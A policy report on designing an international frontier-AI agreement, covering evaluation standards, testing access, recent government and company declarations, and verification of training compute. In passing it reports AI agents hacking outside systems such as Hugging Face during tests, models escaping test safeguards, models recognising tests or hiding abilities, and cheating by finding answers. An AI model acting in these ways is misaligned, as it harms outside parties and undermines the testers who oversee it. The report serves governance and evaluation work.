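The size of the drop depends on whether a model fails the same questions every time. A model that scores 98% because it always fails the same 2% of questions should pass about 92% of families (0.98^4). A model that scores 98% because it has a 2% chance of failing any question on any try should pass only about 72% (0.98^16). Across the 18 models, Kelly and colleagues found that questions a model always failed and questions it sometimes failed each caused about half of the shortfall.

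The researchers kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had got wrong, so the figures do not show how often a model fails in everyday use. But they do show that a treaty has to specify the number of attempts, and the right number depends on the threat. An attacker can often try again, and a model that succeeds at a break-in 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A safeguard has to work every time, and one that stops 95% of harmful requests has a 60% chance of stopping ten in a row.

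Testers may need fewer than ten attempts per task to estimate an average. In the hacking exercise, uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. But about half of the InterCode puzzles had both successes and failures, so an institute that tried each puzzle only once would have misjudged many of them.

### Graders, people and margins of error

Graders agree less easily on whether an agent behaved safely than on whether a sum is correct. In the third exercise, one AI judge disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans. They classed a request for an agent to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, the human graders failed it for partly complying, while some judges passed it because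 the harm was incomplete.

Human graders also disagreed with one another, for instance on whether it is acceptable to send a doctor a patient's data without removing the name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before the test begins. A treaty's technical body could keep a set of graded examples and require each institute's judges, human or automated, to match those grades closely enough before their scores count.

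Shared standards would also need a rule for scoring refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the harmless attempts in *Humanity's First Exam*, which lowered its strict score from 67% to 63%. Counting refusals as failures makes sense when measuring usefulness, but it would be a mistake in a test of dangerous ability, because the model may refuse to do something it can do.

Human baselines give scores meaning, but they depend on which people and questions the testers choose. In Kelly's study, people working with pen and paper, without a calculator or internet access, answered 80% of all the candidate questions correctly. The researchers then dropped faulty questions and those that fewer than three in four people had solved. The human score on the rest was 91%, so a government could truthfully report either number as the human baseline.

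Margins of error are the easiest part to standardise, and perhaps the most neglected. The third exercise used 156 tasks in each language, so a score of 50% has a margin of about eight points either way. Two institutes that report 46% and 53% may therefore have measured the same level of performance. If the treaty's threshold is 50%, the right response is more testing. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 2,400 tasks.

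A common report could list:

- the threat, and the parts of it that the test leaves out
- the model's exact version, its host, and which safeguards were on
- the instructions, tools and reasoning effort, and the settings that testers tried and rejected
- the number of tasks and attempts, and the way testers combined them into a score
- the graders, and how often they disagreed
- the people behind the human baseline, and the conditions they worked under
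- the margin of error
- the score of a reference model on the same test

The Network's guide already calls for most of this, and for complete logs. The reference model would be an addition. Each institute would run its test on the same open-weight model, as the three institutes did with Llama, before testing anything new. If two institutes' scores for the reference model differed, they would know that their methods differed and could fix them before arguing about a secret model.

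### What the standards bodies have written

Formal standards cover how companies should manage AI in much more detail than how to test a frontier model. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO's best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It sets requirements for an organisation's policies, risk assessments and records, and auditors can certify a company against it. It includes no test of dangerous abilities, so a company could be certified regardless of what its models can do. ISO has also started a series on testing AI, numbered 42119, with planned parts on red-teaming and on systems that generate text.

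Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have a more direct legal role. Once the European Commission accepts one of their standards under the AI Act, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The Commission asked them for the first standards in 2023, and they missed the original deadline of April 2025. That request covered high-risk systems such as recruitment software. Frontier developers can rely on the Code of Practice until a European standard for their models exists.

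According to the Network's guide, the Code requires their evaluations to be internally valid (the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test), externally valid (the result holds outside the test) and reproducible (others can repeat it). Those are the right requirements, but the British and American reading scores could both have met them.

The Network's members discussed the guide at a meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The guide is the most practical of these texts, but it covers only tests that software can grade. It excludes tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, trials of whether a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. Most of the duties in a treaty would depend on those tests. The guide also draws heavily on a draft from NIST, the American standards institute, which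 may make it less attractive to China.

A treaty's technical body could adopt the Network's guide as a first version and add rules for agents without waiting for ISO, which usually takes years to agree on a standard. It could then offer the result to ISO later. China takes part in ISO, so it might more easily accept a standard that began with America's partners if ISO issued it.

### Who would test, and with what access

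Four kinds of tester could do the work.

| Tester | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model and can test it throughout training | Has a commercial interest in the result |
| Accredited private evaluator | Adds staff and specialist skills | Often depends on the developer for access and income |
| National institute | Can use secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks | Other governments may not trust it |
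| Shared international body | Answers to no single state | Would hold many countries' secrets, and does not exist yet |

A combination of evaluators would work better than any one alone. Microsoft recommends testing by the company, then by qualified outsiders, and by governments for the most serious risks. The same order would suit a treaty. A shared body would check methods and run the reference model instead of testing every product.

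*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for an independent evaluator. First, it must be able to exercise its own judgement and publish without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies its computers. Second, it must have the means to run and repeat tests. Third, it must be able to continue its work from one model to the next. A university with free credits from an AI company might meet the first condition and fail the other two.

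A country can take part in shared evaluations without being able to run the tests itself. For the third exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote ten fraud tasks, translated and graded material in Kiswahili, and helped analyse the hacking results, but Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model in any of the three exercises. They also studied twelve African projects, where evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computers, funding or model access behind it never became more than partly independent. Palacio wants developing economies to have a voice, and these findings suggest that they would need guaranteed computing time and a right to publish as well as a seat in the meetings.

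What testers can find out depends on their access:

1. With ordinary access, they send questions and read the answers, which is enough to test the safeguards that customers meet.
2. With safeguards switched off, they can measure dangerous abilities.
3. With the model's written reasoning and full logs, they can look for cheating and signs that it has recognised the test.
4. With access to the weights, or permission to train a copy, they can look for abilities that the model does not show when asked.

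Developers have good reason to resist the fourth level, because each extra copy of the weights could be stolen. Testers could work at that level on the developer's premises.

Accreditation could let countries share the work of testing. Laboratories that test food or building materials already follow ISO/IEC 17025, a general standard that requires them to show that their staff are competent and to compare results with other laboratories. National accreditation bodies recognise one another's laboratories, so an exporter need not repeat every test abroad. The same system could confirm that a laboratory testing AI models keeps proper records and gets the expected score for a reference model. Experts would still have to settle the scientific question of whether the test measures the danger.

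### Testing before release

The American scheme is voluntary. Under the executive order of June 2026, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it "to other trusted partners". The 30 days can therefore end before a limited early release, which may itself come before the public release. The order protects the developer's trade secrets and requires precautions against leaks by insiders.

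The United States already had a testing programme at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. OpenAI and Anthropic had joined earlier, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). All five developers therefore accept some government testing that no law requires.

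The White House did not publish its voluntary testing framework, the testing measures or the start date for companies, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation* announced agreements with both CAISI and the British institute. The question matters for a treaty because, if the framework rules out agreements like the British one, no other government could repeat an American test before release.

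Microsoft's December 2026 paper argues that the law should go further and require government testing before release for models at "the true frontier", because such models may have new abilities and poorly understood risks, and governments hold expertise and sensitive data that companies lack. Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves*, lists this as one of Microsoft's five requests to American lawmakers.

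Microsoft also asks governments to make their test specifications and evaluators' qualifications compatible, so that one country can accept another's results. That would save Microsoft from repeating the same tests in every market, and it would save smaller countries money too. This compatibility is close to what Palacio means by shared standards.

A compulsory test can still be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that under an American plan for compulsory testing by CAISI, the agency could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The rule would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to test models on time.

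National institutes would find it difficult to keep up with new models. Of the 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam*, companies released 16 between late July and late November 2026. If a national institute had tested each of those for 30 days, it would have been testing four at a time on average. Several were small models that a treaty would probably exempt, but the list covers only three companies. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers. That seems right for the most dangerous subjects, and private evaluators could do the routine work.

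Thirty days is also too short for a trial with hundreds of volunteers. If a treaty's duties begin with training, a 30-day period could serve only as a final check.

### Realistic tests and safe tests

A model may behave differently when something in the task suggests it is a test. In the third exercise, one agent agreed to create a false identity and use it to apply for an American social security number, while describing the task as a simulation and advising responsible use. The testers counted at least seven such cases in English. The Network warns that a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this is an open research problem.

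A test result could mislead because a model might behave well only when it recognises the test, or might hide an ability and score too low. Extra training on the task can help testers find hidden abilities, which is one reason to give them the deepest level of access. It helps less in predicting how a model will behave when nobody is testing it.

Making a test more realistic also raises the risk that it will harm real people. For fraud and data leaks, the third exercise used only imitation tools, so an agent that "sent" stolen data sent it nowhere. That prevented harm, but the imitations also revealed that the setting was a test. One copy of GitHub, for example, did not accept ordinary search commands. The British institute, by contrast, left internet access on in its July 2026 test, and the models acted against real people. A sensible rule would cut off the internet unless the test cannot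 work without it, require a second team to check the connection before each run, and have someone watch live with the power to stop the run. With the internet usually cut off, more convincing imitations would be worth paying for, and institutes could share the cost.

Biology tests raise a similar problem, because a detailed set of questions about making a pathogen is partly a guide to making one. When a harmless stand-in won't work, testers should keep the questions on only a few computers.

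### Secret questions that go out of date

If an institute publishes its test questions, they can end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then answer them correctly without having the ability they test. But if the questions stay secret, other governments have to trust that they are fair. *Humanity's First Exam* compromises by publishing 112 questions, about a fifth of the total, and keeping the other 432 private. Anyone can see what kind of questions the exam contains, and a model that scores much higher on the public questions than on the private ones was probably trained on the public set.

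Where states distrust each other, the institute running a test could first give the other states a digital fingerprint of its questions, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Reviewers whom both sides accept could later read the questions in a secure room and confirm that they match the fingerprint. This would prove that nobody had changed the questions, but not that they were good. The classified American cyber tests will probably remain closed even to these reviewers, so other countries would need their own tests.

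Even secret questions become too easy as models improve. The maths problems in the 2024 pilot were already almost too easy when the institutes chose them. A treaty should therefore not name particular benchmarks. The technical body could replace a test once several models score above, say, 90%, and run the old and new versions on the same models so that their scores can be compared.

### Languages other than English

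Safeguards that hold in English may fail in another language, but not in a consistent pattern. In the third exercise, agents behaved slightly more safely in English overall, but one model did worse in French than in English and the other did better. The AI judges disagreed with human graders most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a country that relied on automated grading would get its least reliable results in those languages.

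Hidden instructions misled agents less often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian testers concluded that the models only seemed safer because they were worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi, and expect them to become less safe as they improve.

Translation also changes the test. The institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools. Sometimes a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, and the tool stopped working. For the Hindi version, Singapore replaced a Kenyan mobile payment service with an Indian one, which made the task more natural but no longer identical. A treaty could keep this manageable by having evaluators measure dangerous abilities in the model's strongest language and test safeguards in many languages, including those the model handles badly. Native speakers should check a sample of the grades.

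### What testers can still measure

A successful attempt is the most reliable evidence of what a model can do. If a model breaks into a realistic copy of a company's network, it has that ability, whether or not it detected the test. The main exception is cheating, since models sometimes find the answers online or in a file that the testers left behind. Someone therefore has to read the transcripts of successful attempts before anyone relies on the results.

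Failure gives weaker evidence, but it is still worth reporting with a number. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts, testers can be 95% confident that its success rate under those conditions is below about 3%. Better instructions or more computing power might change the result. A treaty could make such findings expire after six months, or whenever the developer substantially improves the model or the tools around it.

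Comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute scores. An institute that runs this year's model and last year's on the same tasks, with the same effort, can tell whether ability has risen sharply even if the tasks are somewhat artificial, because many of their faults affect both results and partly cancel out. However, a newer model may be better at recognising tests. Two governments might disagree about how dangerous a model is but still agree that it is much more capable than the one before, which would be enough to require independent testing.

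## Which governments and companies support these elements?

Between 21 September and 23 November 2026, governments and AI companies issued four statements on frontier AI. Independent testing and sharing news of serious incidents have the broadest support. The signatories have said much less about which models the rules should cover or when a developer must stop.

- **Call for Control of Frontier AI Models** (21 September). Norway and Finland led this appeal by heads of state, heads of government and ministers.
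- **Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities** (29 September). Donald Trump signed it with executives of six American technology companies. It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI on the same day.
- **Paris Call for AI Safety and Security** (9 November). Governments and companies agreed it at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted at the Élysée Palace.
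- **Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity** (23 November). It came out of a summit that Barbados and the United Nations held for more than 250 delegates. At the close, António Guterres asked UN member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk within a year.

### The texts against the four elements

| Text | Definition of a frontier model | Thresholds | Incident reporting | Evaluation |
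|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | None | Mentioned, without levels | Shared reports of serious incidents, with no deadline | Testing before deployment, by evaluators with enough access |
| Joint Commitment | None | None | Reports to the company's own board | Outside auditors check the company's controls |
| Paris Call | None | None | Common classification and early warnings, still to be worked out | Common framework and comparable published results |
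| Bridgetown summit, including Guterres's request | A request for common terms | None reported | Openness about serious incidents and near misses | Comparable, independent tests and local testing capacity |

Without a definition, a company can decide for itself whether a promise by "developers of frontier models" applies to it. The companies that signed the Paris Call include Synthesia, which makes video avatars, and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. Neither is likely to have trained a model using 10^26 FLOP. Guterres raised this problem in Bridgetown, where he asked for common terms, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026).

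The signatories of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They do not name any thresholds, and crossing one would lead only to a meeting. They also do not say who would tell the institution that a model had crossed a threshold.

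In the Paris Call, developers promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". That would include unreleased models, which European law mostly does not cover. But the developers do not say what would trigger a shutdown. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. The article's summary points to the absence of shared risk limits.

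The complaint is accurate, and the Paris Call is in one way weaker than the earlier Seoul commitments. Its signatories cite those commitments as groundwork but do not repeat the promise to withhold a model that no safeguard could make safe enough. In their defence, there is not yet an agreed measure of risk on which to base a shared limit.

The Paris signatories go into the most detail on incidents. They discuss sharing information on serious cyber incidents, failures of control and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". That wording is broad enough to cover the July test of Mythos 5, which no American state law would have required anyone to report. But the signatories only "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. They "agree to publish" evaluation findings in the same text, so they could have made a firmer commitment on incidents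 if they had wanted to. The governments did commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers, who may be the only source of information about an incident that a developer hides.

The Joint Commitment allows companies to keep safety problems private. An independent board committee receives reports from the staff who run the safety controls and from internal and external auditors, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). None of the four "layers of controls and audits" in the text requires anyone to notify a government.

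All four texts favour some kind of outside evaluation, but they mean different things by it. The Call for Control asks companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing". None of the leaders promises a law, and "mandatory" could mean that governments will require the testing or only that companies will require it of themselves.

The outside auditors in the Joint Commitment would check whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. This is useful, but it doesn't evaluate the model's capabilities, so an auditor could find every control in order at a company whose own tests had underestimated what its model can do. The company also picks the auditor, and the four layers don't require anyone to publish the findings.

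The Paris Call comes closest to what Palacio means by shared standards. According to its text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories will build a common evaluation framework, publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and create a public repository that could hold testing tools and results. They also give a role to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members have already run joint tests.

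Two qualifications weaken this. Signatories promise to follow only the safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so an American developer whose government sets no binding standard has little to comply with. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate" and in line with existing practices, so a company that now gives few outsiders access may not have to give more.

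### Who signed, and when

The Finnish president's office lists 22 signatories of the Call for Control from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 countries, and the Future of Life Institute counts 22. Both may have counted names instead of countries, or more countries may have signed later, since the call remained open to new signatories.

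The lists for the Paris Call differ more.

| Where the count comes from | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Stanciuc, 10 November | Six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway | Ten, including Sakana AI |
| Government of the Netherlands, 10 November | Nine: the same six, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom | Nine, without Sakana AI |
| Macron's message to Bridgetown, 23 November | 18 | 11 "AI leaders" |

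Growth alone does not explain the difference between the first two rows, because Stanciuc's article came out several hours after the Dutch page. It probably relied on an older list. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports the totals from Macron's video message without names. The Dutch list is therefore the best guide to who has signed, even though it is out of date. The French government's page, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), carries the same declaration.

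Five of the nine governments on the Dutch list had already backed the September call. The Paris Call added Britain, France and Japan, all large economies. Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa backed the September call but are not on the Dutch list, although some may have signed later.

Company support splits along different lines.

| Company | Joint Commitment | Paris Call, Dutch list |
|---|---|---|
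| OpenAI, Anthropic | Signed | Signed |
| Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia | Signed | Not signed |
| Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Synthesia | Not signed | Signed |
| Chinese developers | Not signed | Not signed |

OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for more than the Joint Commitment contains. On 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council. They called for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Delangue had a particular reason to care about disclosure, because OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face during a test that summer. On 29 September, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with Trump that does not require companies to disclose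 such incidents to outsiders.

The two positions are compatible if the companies see the White House accord as a minimum. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta used the same words.

### The United States: self-policing

According to Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute and wants much stricter rules, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in September, when world leaders met at the UN General Assembly. That account fits what Trump said in Washington a week later. He argued that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". If people use the models for harm, he said, "we are going to nab them". Duball adds in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*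 that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would do this.

Those agencies can pursue a criminal who misuses a model, but they are less suited to a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, where the model acted against an outsider during its own developer's test. Complexity is also a doubtful reason to leave the matter to companies, since the American government already tests frontier models. De Mooy (2026) describes the government's early-access scheme in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*.

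Trump called the Joint Commitment "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it. He still opposes federal legislation, and Congress is at an impasse. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and the text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). That allowance is the main opening for developing the accord into something an international agreement could build on.

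The United States objects to international authority over AI but has been willing to talk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in Macron's meeting, though the United States did not sign. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans complained of Chinese misuse of the technology and the Chinese of American restrictions. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

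The nuclear understanding is the kind of agreement the two governments have found possible. They did not have to define a frontier model, accept inspectors, create a new institution or show each other their models. Most of what Palacio wants would require at least one of these steps. Direct talks also suit both governments because no third country gets a vote. The drawback for everyone else is that the two could settle matters such as nuclear command and leave out incident reporting.

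### China: development and the United Nations

China set out its aims in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The initiative calls for all countries to have an equal right to develop AI and opposes exclusive groups that hold others back, by which China mainly means American export controls and alliances. It also supports testing AI according to its level of risk, and UN discussions about an international AI institution. In July 2024, the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries. A year later, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai.

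China's stated position is closer than the American one to the third demand in the Call for Control, for an international institution. However, China has not signed that call, and its support for an institution does not mean it would let one examine a Chinese model. The initiative's emphasis on sovereignty suggests China would resist such an examination.

Guterres's request may be easier for China to accept than the Paris Call, because it comes through the UN and gives developing countries a prominent place. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported it in Chinese and English. 谭's Chinese account opens with the huge gap between countries in their ability to deal with AI risks, a theme that matches Chinese policy. State media coverage is weak evidence of what Chinese diplomats would sign, but it suggests that the government is comfortable with the subject.

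### The middle powers

The leaders behind the September call argue that AI is advancing faster than anyone can manage it, and cite AI systems that have already escaped test safeguards and entered real systems. Most of their countries do not host a leading frontier developer, so they would bear some of the risk with little say over it. This explains why they want an international body more than the US government does.

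The signatories are more varied than American allies alone. They include the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates and the presidents of Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa. Palacio wants roughly this breadth, but the two countries that concern her most are not among the signatories.

The signatories' best leverage is access to their markets. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to sell in a market. That would make a voluntary declaration a condition of trade, but the principles would first need much more precise wording. A customs official or a court could not tell whether a company had supported evaluation "where appropriate". The European Commission is better placed than the other signatories because it can already enforce the AI Act against any developer that sells in the EU.

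Britain was not part of the September call, but Stanciuc reports that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the coming British presidency of the G20. The G20 has the advantage of including the United States, China and India, but it decides by consensus, so any of them could block a text.

### Access and testing in the Global South

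Government interest in AI has spread quickly. At the 2026 General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about it, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's July dialogue in Geneva had never taken part in a discussion of AI before.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argues that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI cannot protect its people. When an interviewer asked whether a frontier developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, she said yes. She also says companies should have to provide a "kill switch" as a condition of sale, so that her government could cut off access to their models in an emergency.

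These demands deal with different dangers. A kill switch would help if a model used by Barbadian hospitals or ministries began to malfunction. It would not stop an agent attacking from a server abroad, or open-weight models that people in Barbados had already downloaded. Compensation would cover the attack from abroad, but only after the damage, and only if somebody could show whose model it was. Mottley's case for liability therefore depends on incident reporting, since a bank would need the developer's records to prove its claim.

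The Bridgetown Call to Action urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run AI models, to give each country a basic level of computing power. Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI capacity.

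Funding for chips directly affects shared evaluation. UN scientists advising on AI argue that countries should test models in their own languages, because models perform worse and can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. Testers where these languages are spoken need computers and access to the models to do this. The risk is that wealthier governments will offer training courses and treat the demand for chip funding as met.

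Summit participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* quotes Finland's minister Lulu Ranne as saying that the summit had heeded the September call. Guterres wants his framework to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models. In September he warned that the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026).

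His timetable is ambitious. He told reporters that member states should "begin discussions" and have a framework within a year. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

### Critics who prefer voluntary or national rules

Some supporters of the Joint Commitment think it already does most of what is needed. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more guarded. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions remain unanswered. One advantage of a voluntary accord is that the companies could start work at once while Congress remained deadlocked.

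Events at OpenAI give reason to doubt that internal controls are enough. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the people responsible for safety saw a problem but couldn't make anyone act on it. An independent board committee might have helped, but it would have answered to the same company, and the people whose systems the models attacked would still have had no right to a warning.

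Other critics want compulsory rules without waiting for an international agreement. Aguirre calls on every country to license AI companies before they develop or release a system, and to exclude from its market those that fail basic safety requirements. He also wants to make executives criminally liable for significant harm and to halt the most dangerous work, particularly on AI that improves itself. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that only "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks.

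National licensing would work best in the countries where developers train their models, since other countries can only keep the models out of their markets. It could still help an international agreement, because governments with similar licensing laws could more easily accept one another's definitions and tests. If their laws differed too much, negotiators would still face conflicting thresholds, as they do now.

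### Which absences matter most

The most important missing government is the United States, home to all five leading developers that Epoch AI tracks. Unless American security rules prevent it, OpenAI and Anthropic can keep some Paris promises without their government, by publishing comparable test results or warning a foreign ministry about an intrusion. But they cannot commit the United States to a legal definition of a frontier model or give a foreign authority the power to halt training in Texas.

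China's absence is nearly as serious, because it affects how long any rule would stay effective. If the American lead is about seven months, as Finke estimates, a dangerous ability that appears first in an American laboratory could appear in a Chinese one within a year. Limits on American developers alone would also revive the objection that kept the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol. No Chinese company has joined the Joint Commitment or appears on the published Paris lists. But Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, which suggests that Chinese developers can take part when the invitation and the text suit them.

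Google is the most important company missing from the Paris Call. The AI Act applies to Google in Europe whether or not it signs, so European regulators lose little. Countries outside the EU have no such law, and if a public repository of test results omitted Google's models, those countries could not compare some of the most capable systems they are likely to buy.

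## How could the agreement be verified and enforced?

Governments that count training compute mostly rely on developers' own reports. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared the rules of the EU, the United States and Britain and found that none has an independent technical way to check whether a reported total is right or whether a developer has disclosed every large run. A regulator can demand records from a company at home, but neither the US nor the Chinese government can demand them from a company in the other's country.

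The law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more cautious about timing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, they judge that rules for computations in data centres are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. The evidence needed also depends on who has to be convinced. An auditor can already inspect a developer that cooperates, but a rival government will want evidence that could not have been staged.

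| What an outsider must check | Main means | Maturity | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared training compute | Chip inventories, data-centre records, electricity use, inspections | Mostly usable now | Hidden clusters and totals close to the threshold |
| Whether a model crossed a threshold | Outside tests during training, saved copies of the model | Usable with cooperation | Abilities that testers fail to bring out |
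| Whether a developer withheld an incident | Whistleblowers, victims, audits of logs | Usable but patchy | Incidents nobody noticed, and deleted logs |
| Whether a test happened as reported | Transcripts, repeat tests, fingerprints of the weights | Usable with cooperation | A flawed test that everyone ran correctly |

### Checking a declared total

Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model declares 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, from 20,000 chips running for 139 days at 40% of their peak speed. Inspectors can count the chips, compare the number with the seller's records, and check the dates against the data centre's logs. They can also check the electricity use. Together, 20,000 chips of this class draw about 20 megawatts, so the run should have used about 67 gigawatt-hours.

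The 40% figure is the weak point. At 50%, the same chips would have performed 1.2 × 10^26 operations in the same time, which is above the American threshold, and the electricity bill would have been about the same. Records like these can expose a developer that left out half its chips, but they can't show whether a developer near the threshold has crossed it.

Software can also guess from a cloud company's records of chip use and network traffic whether a cluster is training an AI model. Ansari reports 95% accuracy in cooperative settings. If inspectors screened 1,000 clusters and ten were secretly being used for a large training run, software with a 5% error rate would catch nine or ten of them but also wrongly flag about 50 others, so five out of six alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically tested how the software performs against a developer that is trying to fool it.

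A meter built into each chip would be better. Current chips count their own operations, but their owners can access those counters through the chips' basic software. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. By that estimate, an agreement signed tomorrow would have no such meters for five and a half to eight years. *Article VII*, part of a draft treaty against superintelligence, similarly warns that chip owners could probably get around today's remote monitoring.

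One way around the problem, proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), is to record the data that enters and leaves a cluster instead of changing its chips. Neither side would then have to trust a processor the other side made. The recordings would provide evidence of how a developer used the chips, but someone would still have to work out whether that use was allowed.

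Until such tools exist, inspectors will mostly have to visit sites in person. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive, and live video tours directed by an auditor as relatively established and somewhat less invasive. It suggests practising these methods on export controls, where governments need them anyway, before an AI agreement depends on them.

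Synthetic data would be harder to check than chips. The European method counts the compute used to generate it toward the training total, so a developer close to the threshold has a reason to pass the data off as human writing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could run AI-text detectors on the training data, but says that methods for proving which data trained a model need more research.

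### Chips that nobody declares

An accurate count of declared chips is of little use if a state also has undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that finding hidden chips would be the first part of verification to fail as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

The public record has large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has located the buildings that house only about 15% of them. They estimate that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. An intelligence agency could presumably trace and locate more chips.

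Cooling equipment reveals the presence of a data centre. The table combines the findings with the time each cluster would need to reach two thresholds, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Chips | What a satellite could see | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 29 days | 7 hours |
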